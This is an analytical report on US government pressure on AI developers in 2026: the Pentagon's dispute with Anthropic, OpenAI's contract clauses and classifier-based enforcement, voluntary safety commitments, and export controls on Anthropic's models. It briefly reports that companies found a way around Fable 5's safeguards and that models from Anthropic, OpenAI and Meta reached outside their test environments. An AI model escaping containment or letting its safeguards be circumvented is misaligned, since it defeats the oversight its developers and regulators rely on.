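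The judge did not describe how the last draft treated the two limits, so "very close" could mean that the Pentagon was about to accept them or that Anthropic was about to soften them. The talks then failed. A person familiar with them partly blamed public attacks on Anthropic by Trump and his officials, according to Thubron. An internal memo that a news site published the same day probably did not help. In it, Amodei accused the Pentagon and Anthropic's rival OpenAI of lying about their new agreement with each other.

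The government soon had another reason to deal with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced that it would offer Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding software flaws, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together. Around that time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA had begun deploying the model.

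Michael defended the difference in treatment in May, calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair weaknesses, Freedom Bunker reports. The distinction makes some sense, since an agency that uses a model to check its own software is not depending on it in battle, and neither of Anthropic's two limits restricts that work. The government could therefore use Mythos without either side giving up its position on Claude. It is harder to explain why an agency would let a company it suspected of planning sabotage look for weaknesses in its systems.

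The government badly wanted Anthropic's model, which kept the company in contact with the officials who had banned it but did not prevent the ban. The model's importance also led Hegseth to threaten to take Claude by compulsion. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers until the department lifted the order. Reports do not connect the order with the Pentagon dispute, but it showed that the government could interrupt Anthropic's main business without changing or canceling a contract.

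Anthropic's bargaining power also fades as the government finds substitutes. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows away from Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's two limits no longer apply to those workflows, though the new suppliers may have similar ones.

*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. In early September, Michael reaffirmed the designation a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

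The appeals court upheld the second designation on 25 September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things that Anthropic refused to do. That leaves open whether it was still using Claude for something else.

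## What limits on military use did other AI developers keep?

OpenAI kept three stated limits on what the Pentagon may do with its models, but most of the contract language behind them forbids only what American law or Pentagon policy already forbids. Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for any lawful use. Outsiders cannot tell whether those four kept limits of their own, because their contracts are unpublished.

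OpenAI and Google had fewer limits on military use to give up in 2026 than Anthropic did. They and Meta had loosened or dropped their rules on military work between January 2024 and February 2025, before the Pentagon threatened any AI developer.

### Rules that developers loosened without a threat

OpenAI's usage policy once banned military use outright. TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic* reports that the company removed the ban in January 2024 and later signed a contract with Anduril, a defence company. OpenAI employees have said that the Pentagon used the company's models even while the ban was in force, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft had a licence to the technology and sold it through Azure, where OpenAI's policy did not apply.

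Meta let anyone download its Llama models under a licence that banned military use. In November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. According to news reports at the time, the exception also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025.

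There is no sign that an official demanded any of these changes. The prospect of contracts explains OpenAI's change best, since within about a year and a half of dropping its ban, the company was working with Anduril and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It explains Meta's less well, because Meta gave Llama away and earned little when an agency used it. Meta and Google both said that democracies needed to lead in AI, which they may have believed, but a company that only wanted government business would have said the same.

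Competition is a simpler explanation for Google's decision to drop its pledge than a wish to please the second Trump administration, because OpenAI and Meta had already opened their models to defence work under the Biden administration. But Google dropped the pledge in early 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office, and only people inside the company could rule out a political motive.

### How OpenAI reached its agreement

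OpenAI negotiated its agreement for classified work in about two days, according to a New York Times account summarised in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. By that account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contacted Emil Michael one day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and they had a framework within 24 hours. Altman announced the deal on 27 February, hours after publicly backing Anthropic for standing firm.

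OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company signed because it thought the military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the developers. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, its talks weakened Anthropic's bargaining position by giving the Pentagon the prospect of another supplier while Anthropic was still negotiating.

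### What the three limits forbid

OpenAI says nobody may use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. Its contract with the Pentagon begins by allowing use of the system "for all lawful purposes", so the later clauses add limits beyond the law only if they prohibit otherwise lawful uses.

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract does not appear to restrict the Pentagon beyond existing law and the Pentagon's own policy. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of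 force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. If it decided that a weapon needed no human to approve each strike, the clause would not prevent OpenAI's model from directing that weapon. The contract's requirement to test such systems carefully comes from the same directive.

The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same gap. OpenAI says it rules out, for example, "social credit" systems, in which a government scores its citizens' behaviour. But the published contract language doesn't mention such systems, and covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under existing law or policy.

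OpenAI's first surveillance clause was no stronger. It required the Pentagon to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several intelligence laws, and it ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. But American agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explains in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026). An agency that bought enough data and had an AI model analyse it could legally carry out something close to mass surveillance. Anthropic had raised the same problem.

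On 2 March, three days after the announcement, OpenAI published two additions to the contract. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Under the second, the Pentagon accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of these people, including with personal data bought from companies.

This is the only published clause that probably forbids something the law allows. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought that if officials applied it in good faith, it would restrict the use of commercial data more than current law does. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, he then described how a Pentagon lawyer might get around it.

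Carson's imaginary lawyer could first claim that analysing purchased data is not "surveillance", because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause cites, uses that word for intercepting communications. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to avoid, but both suggest watching a particular target over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York might count as neither.

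There is a good answer to the first step, because the clause mentions commercially acquired data, and those words would be pointless if using such data could never count as surveillance. The second step is harder to answer. Critics quoted in *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to curb mass surveillance* (Kundu, 2026) also objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". These might permit incidental collection, in which an agency gathers Americans' data while looking for something else. A court may never settle these questions, because only OpenAI and the Pentagon are parties to the contract, and the people whose data an agency searched would probably never find out.

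OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The two published additions do not include this promise, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is binding. Before the amendments, Jain had said that a similar assurance would reduce the range of uses but not solve the problem. Other parts of the military can analyse much the same data under the laws that govern ordinary operations.

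### What happens if the rules change?

Clauses that depend on existing law and policy limit military use only as much as those rules do. OpenAI responds that its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today, so the Pentagon would have to follow those versions even if the rules later changed.

The published language of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon ties the limits to a fixed version of policy most clearly for weapons testing, where it cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The clause on human control refers only to law, regulation and policy, without a date. Jain told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the Pentagon from changing its policies. According to thezvi, almost all the legal opinions on the contract rejected OpenAI's reading.

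The weapons limit is especially vulnerable because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without asking Congress. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but a use newly allowed by a revised directive might not break them.

### Can technical control replace a strict contract?

OpenAI argues that its limits do not depend mainly on the contract's wording. It runs the models on cloud servers and decides which safety software to use with them, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also work with the Pentagon. The company says these measures together let it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits.

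Anthropic had stricter terms, but the California court found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a request after delivery. A loose contract with a working filter could prevent more misuse than a strict contract that nobody can check. thezvi disputes the contrast, writing that Claude Gov already had classifiers that could refuse requests. The court's account deserves more weight because it rests on sworn declarations, while thezvi relied partly on private sources.

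Cloud hosting may be a weaker safeguard against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests, because a weapon with a data connection could receive instructions from a distant server. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made little difference because it expected any such use to run in the cloud anyway.

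Classifiers also have trouble recognising surveillance, because individual requests can look harmless. One of Carson's examples is a search for everyone in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near a certain street on a certain day. An investigator might run this search once after an attack, or a program might run it for every street in the city. A filter that checks one request at a time cannot easily distinguish the two. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice the pattern if they can see enough of the requests.

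The filters are also useful only if OpenAI may refuse lawful requests. thezvi writes that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the wording partly because of a belief that an "all lawful use" contract would make such refusals illegal. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety software, but the contract language it has published does not include that right.

The Pentagon wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says the phrase did not appear in the final version of its $200 million contract (Direct Message News, 2026, *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract*). If so, OpenAI or someone else got the demand removed before signing, but the Pentagon could still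 complain about refusals later.

OpenAI could respond to such complaints by making its classifiers less strict without changing its public limits, and outsiders would have no way to notice. By contrast, when Yale suspended its nondiscrimination rule for the military, students could see the recruiters on campus. Technical control helps a developer enforce a commitment, but it also makes symbolic compliance easier to hide.

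### What the other companies accepted

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to classified use before Anthropic received its ultimatum. Warren cites an Axios report of the deal from 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. Musk's rocket company SpaceX now includes xAI.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and mentions no limits set by a company. According to the Miami Herald, the Pentagon said the companies had accepted "any lawful use".

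Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. This is the broadest wording reported, but the differences in wording may have no practical effect. Google's most important change came 15 months earlier, when it dropped the pledge that would have made such an agreement awkward.

Microsoft and Amazon mainly provide the computing infrastructure (Curry, 2026, *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*). Their policies still matter because the Pentagon can use a developer's model through another company's cloud, as it did earlier with OpenAI's models on Azure. A developer that wants to keep a limit therefore has to include it in its contract with the cloud company as well.

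The agreements with Reflection and Nvidia could make developers' limits less important. Reflection is a startup that makes open-source AI, according to DW, although Warren noted in July that it had not yet publicly released a model. If the Pentagon can run and modify an open model on its own computers, the developer doesn't control any filters on it. If such a model were good enough to replace the closed ones, the Pentagon would have an alternative whenever a developer objected to a use.

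The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one. The agreements also increased the pressure on Anthropic. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the agreements would persuade Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard.

Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts by 20 July. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's language had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. Without the answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies gave up limits, never asked for them, or negotiated undisclosed protections.

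A lawsuit by The Intercept produced records on the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). But a records request takes time, and a developer may have changed its terms by the time the old ones become public.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed its own version of the "any lawful use" clause in March 2026 and withdrew that clause three months later.

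The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. This was stricter in one respect than the language OpenAI published for the Pentagon, because it addressed refusals directly.

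The draft did not require developers to retrain their models, so refusals that came from training could presumably have remained. But a developer might have had to switch off separate filters that enforced its own policies. OpenAI relies on filters of this kind at the Pentagon. The draft also let the government and a vendor revise the licence for a particular order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power might have obtained an exception.

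Industry criticised the draft heavily. GSA's revised version of 17 June removed the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Under that version, the government could use a system only for the purposes in the contract or order, and only with commercially available features.

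MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA issued the final clause on 28 September and that it took effect on 19 October. None of the published accounts of its changes mentions a return of the "any lawful" licence. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its existing regulations, which lets the agency apply it before completing formal rulemaking. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause could therefore still change.

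Vendors' own policies remain vulnerable under the final clause. It overrides their commercial agreements where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government can also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the final version as much improved, but told FedScoop, in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it still left some room for an official to try to coerce a vendor.

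The companies did better here than Anthropic did at the Pentagon, and the procedure probably helped. GSA asked for public comments, so many companies could object together and none had to risk a contract by refusing alone. They also objected to many other terms, including a ban on foreign AI components and the rules on data and intellectual property. The removal of the "any lawful" licence is therefore weak evidence that the industry wanted to defend limits on use. Some vendors may just have disliked giving any customer such a broad licence.

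### What employees' protests changed

Protests have changed companies' written policies, but the changes have not always lasted. Google's employees won a public pledge in 2018, and the company kept it for more than six years. Its leaders dropped it in 2025, and the pledge gave employees no legal power to stop them.

Protest led OpenAI to revise its Pentagon deal within days. Employees publicly questioned the deal, and some users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Kundu reported. OpenAI then added the new surveillance language. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered. He supported the changes but said people should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

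The effect of the employees cannot be separated from that of the customers. The Pentagon also had reason to be flexible, because it had just excluded Anthropic and needed another supplier. The protest strengthened the surveillance clause but did not end the agreement, and the published additions left the weapons clause unchanged. Even so, this is a rare case in which pressure from a developer's own employees and customers tightened a government contract after the company had signed it.

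The table covers the limits that are publicly known. Meta was not among the eight companies in the May announcement.

| Developer | Earlier limit | Present limit | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ban on military use until January 2024 | Three stated limits, in a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" | OpenAI's classifiers, cloud-only hosting and cleared staff, and a right to end the contract after a breach |
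| Google | Pledge against AI for weapons and some surveillance, from 2018 to February 2025 | Reported terms allow "any lawful government purpose"; any further limits are unpublished | Unknown |
| Meta | Licence for Llama banned military use | Exception since November 2024 for national security work by the United States and, reportedly, four allies | Licence terms, since Meta does not control downloaded copies |
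| xAI | No public pledge comparable to Google's | "Any lawful use", according to the Pentagon; any further limits are unpublished | Unknown |
| Microsoft and Amazon | No public pledge comparable to Google's | "Any lawful use", according to the Pentagon; any further limits are unpublished | Unknown |

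## Have AI developers' promises on testing, pausing and release given way to government pressure?

In the known cases, competition has weakened these promises more than government pressure has. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. It said that rivals would not pause with it, and the evidence supports that explanation better than the theory that the Pentagon forced the change. When American officials intervened over the release of new models in June 2026, they wanted fewer people to have access.

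Governments have more reason to support promises about testing than limits on military use, which restrict what they can do with the models they buy. A promise to test a model for dangerous abilities places little burden on the government and gives officials information they can't easily get elsewhere. Governments have therefore often asked for such promises, and their pressure can make the promises stronger. But an election can remove the officials who wanted a promise, and their successors may not care whether developers keep it.

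### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, and report publicly on what their models could do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

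The White House commitments did not include a promise to pause. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards that apply as models grow more capable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. Each company chose its own thresholds and so decided how strict its promise was.

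*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts 12 companies with safety frameworks, including Anthropic. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By that count, at least four of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul still had none in early 2026.

### How well did companies keep promises that nobody opposed?

No government was pressing companies to drop the White House commitments in 2023 and 2024, so the companies' record in those years is a useful baseline. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers independently scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024,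 and the whole team settled the scores on which the two disagreed, about a quarter of the total.

| What the researchers scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| The seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| The eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
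| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The paper also gives 23% for protecting model weights, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment.

These scores measure what companies have shown publicly, which may differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. In other ways the scoring was generous. The average for labelling is high partly because some companies make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

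Wang and colleagues say the main weakness is that the White House created no way to monitor the commitments. MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven companies what they had done, and it also found more progress on testing and labelling than on sharing information.

The study can't show what happened when the government changed, because its evidence stops three weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments remained in place. The companies had made them to Biden's White House, which could no longer fulfil its promise to keep reminding them of their responsibilities. Scoring later documents on the same 30 tests would show whether the companies did less afterwards.

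### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, for example in helping someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not provide them in time, it would pause development and release. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use.

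| Subject | Before 24 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, subject to an escape clause | No pledge to pause |
| Existing safeguards, such as filters against chemical and biological weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory, whatever competitors do |
| Security that could stop a foreign government from stealing the weights | Compulsory at a higher level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
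| Future safety work | Safeguards for higher levels, which Anthropic had largely left undefined | A public roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | One every three to six months, with outside review in limited cases |

Anthropic narrowed its framework but did not repeal it. The old pledge already allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version let it do so if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that many people nevertheless thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

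Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models alone. The company also cited "an anti-regulatory political climate". It argued in the new framework that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

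Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also thought the old rules put pressure on Anthropic's own risk assessments, because a company that must pause once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause or something close to it.

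Anthropic dropped the pledge when it was starting to look burdensome, so a sceptic could conclude that the promise lasted only while it was easy to keep. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think the roadmap and risk reports make Anthropic more transparent, and that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. They were less worried than others about losing the pledge, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic agreed to in Seoul.

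### Did the Pentagon have anything to do with it?

The main evidence for a link is the timing. Anthropic had been negotiating with the Pentagon since the previous autumn, and a company under that much pressure might want to look more flexible.

Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the change was unrelated to the negotiations, Gizmodo reported. A source familiar with the matter told CNN the same, in a story that KRDO carried. Anthropic would probably have denied a link whether or not one existed, so these statements are weak evidence that there was none.

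The history of the revision is better evidence. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he would have started months before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions. He was defending his own work, but he had little reason to invent that date. Anthropic also published a roadmap and its first risk report with the new framework, which it could hardly have written in the hours after Hegseth's meeting.

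Dropping the pledge also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Hegseth wanted officials to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but the pledge concerned when Anthropic could develop and release new models. Two days after dropping it, the company publicly refused his demand. The timing was probably a coincidence. Anthropic could have chosen the publication date with the Pentagon in mind, but there is no evidence that it did.

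The government did affect the decision indirectly. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to require the same safeguards of every developer, which would have removed the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Washington did not do this, and even without a threat from officials, the lack of such rules made the pledge harder to keep. The company listed the political climate among its reasons for the decision. Karnofsky gave this less weight, writing that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws.

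Williams and Freund conclude from Anthropic's argument that, if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should be campaigning for it harder than it has. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already require developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes a framework harder to abolish than to rewrite.

### Testing models before release

The promise to let governments test models has held up better. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to MeriTalk, the administration then renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities.

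In May 2026 CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Experts from other agencies may take part.

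The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary. A developer can therefore presumably withdraw, but the announcement gives no terms for doing so. Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) also depends on developers' consent, because it has no legal power to demand a model.

The Biden and Trump administrations wanted the tests for somewhat different reasons. The Biden administration modelled its institute on safety institutes abroad, while the Trump administration emphasises national security and also wants to know how American AI compares with foreign rivals. Both needed access to unreleased models, which probably helped the agreements survive the change of administration. Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic a pass for sharing information with government, because of their 2024 agreements. Google and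 Microsoft would probably now pass too.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave officials until 1 August to design a broader voluntary scheme. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. The order created no licensing requirement, but it told agencies to build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up significant institutions. Once the government has its own test and a set review period, a developer that declines to take part will at least have to explain why.

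### When officials wanted a release stopped

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

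Officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and imposed the controls when that failed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Anthropic says nobody told it why officials wanted a pause. The company resisted the government's effort less than four months after dropping its own pledge to pause.

The government argued that Anthropic's safeguards did not work. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way around the restrictions on Fable 5 that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, officials had good reason to act before criminals found the same method. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read code and find flaws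 in it. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do this, and that security teams routinely used them for it.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to DW's account of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises. These promises are therefore stronger than an ordinary voluntary commitment, because Anthropic cannot drop them without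 risking another shutdown.

In late June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to, Axios reported. OpenAI complied without an order, perhaps because it agreed with the officials' concerns. But it had also just seen what happened to a competitor that did not pause when asked, so the request probably carried more weight than it would have a month earlier.

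A government might also want earlier, wider or less restricted access than a developer's safety framework allows. Some of these cases come close, but none shows a government asking a developer to break its safety framework. The June executive order sought earlier access through a scheme that developers could decline. Developers give CAISI models without their normal safeguards so that it can test them. The Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions from Anthropic, but those restrictions came from Anthropic's usage policy, not its safety framework.

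### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

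Under the accord, each company should monitor its most advanced models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the clause about break-ins followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside test environments.

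None of these measures requires a company to pause training, delay a release or give the government a model to test. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". He had resisted new safety rules and said that companies should police themselves, so by signing, the companies also supported an alternative to regulation. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

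Compliance with the accord is easier to check than compliance with the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues found the earlier promises often vague and some hard to judge, such as a general commitment to "advancing privacy", whereas it is clear whether a company has an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But the accord doesn't set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could meet its terms with a lenient evaluator. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four measures requires the company to publish them. Outsiders could therefore confirm that a company had hired an auditor without learning whether its safeguards had passed.

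## Can courts or legislation protect an organisation that refuses?

Courts can stop a government from punishing an organisation for what it says, but they rarely make the government keep buying from it. When an organisation refuses the government's terms, the law therefore protects its other income better than the contract in dispute. The protection also depends on why the government acted, and two courts disagreed about that when they reviewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A statute could protect an organisation's limit on how its technology is used by making the disputed use illegal, whoever supplied the technology.

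### When does a funding condition go too far?

The unconstitutional conditions doctrine did not help the law schools in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for all eight participating justices that Congress could have ordered universities to admit military recruiters even without funding the universities, because the Constitution gives it the power to raise armies. If Congress may impose a rule directly, it may also make that rule a condition of a grant. The justices therefore did not have to decide how far funding conditions can go.

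The schools argued that even a direct order would have violated their freedom of speech. Roberts replied that the law governed what schools did and left them free to say what they liked about the military. They might have to email students the time and place of an army interview, but he considered that a minor part of giving recruiters equal access. He also rejected a comparison with the Boy Scouts, who in 2000 had won the right to exclude a gay scoutmaster, because recruiters visit a school for a limited purpose and do not become members of it.

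This reasoning is a problem for any organisation whose commitment is to refuse something. The schools meant to protest when they turned recruiters away, but Roberts pointed out that an observer would not know this unless the school explained it. A limit on how customers may use an AI model could face the same objection, since it restricts a service and does not in itself express an opinion.

The AIDS groups won because the government had required them to state a belief. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for funding. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what the money is for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. In *Rust v. Sullivan*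 (1991), the court had let the government bar abortion counselling in a family planning programme, because clinics could still provide it separately with other money. A group can't separate its beliefs in this way, because if it tells the government that it opposes prostitution, it can't credibly claim to be neutral in the work it pays for itself.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He thought the government could choose partners that shared its aims, and that the condition compelled nobody because a group could decline the money. His argument has some force, since a government trying to change behaviour abroad has reason to want partners that agree with it. But the majority's rule still let the government decide what its AIDS money paid for, and only stopped officials from dictating what positions a group took outside the funded work.

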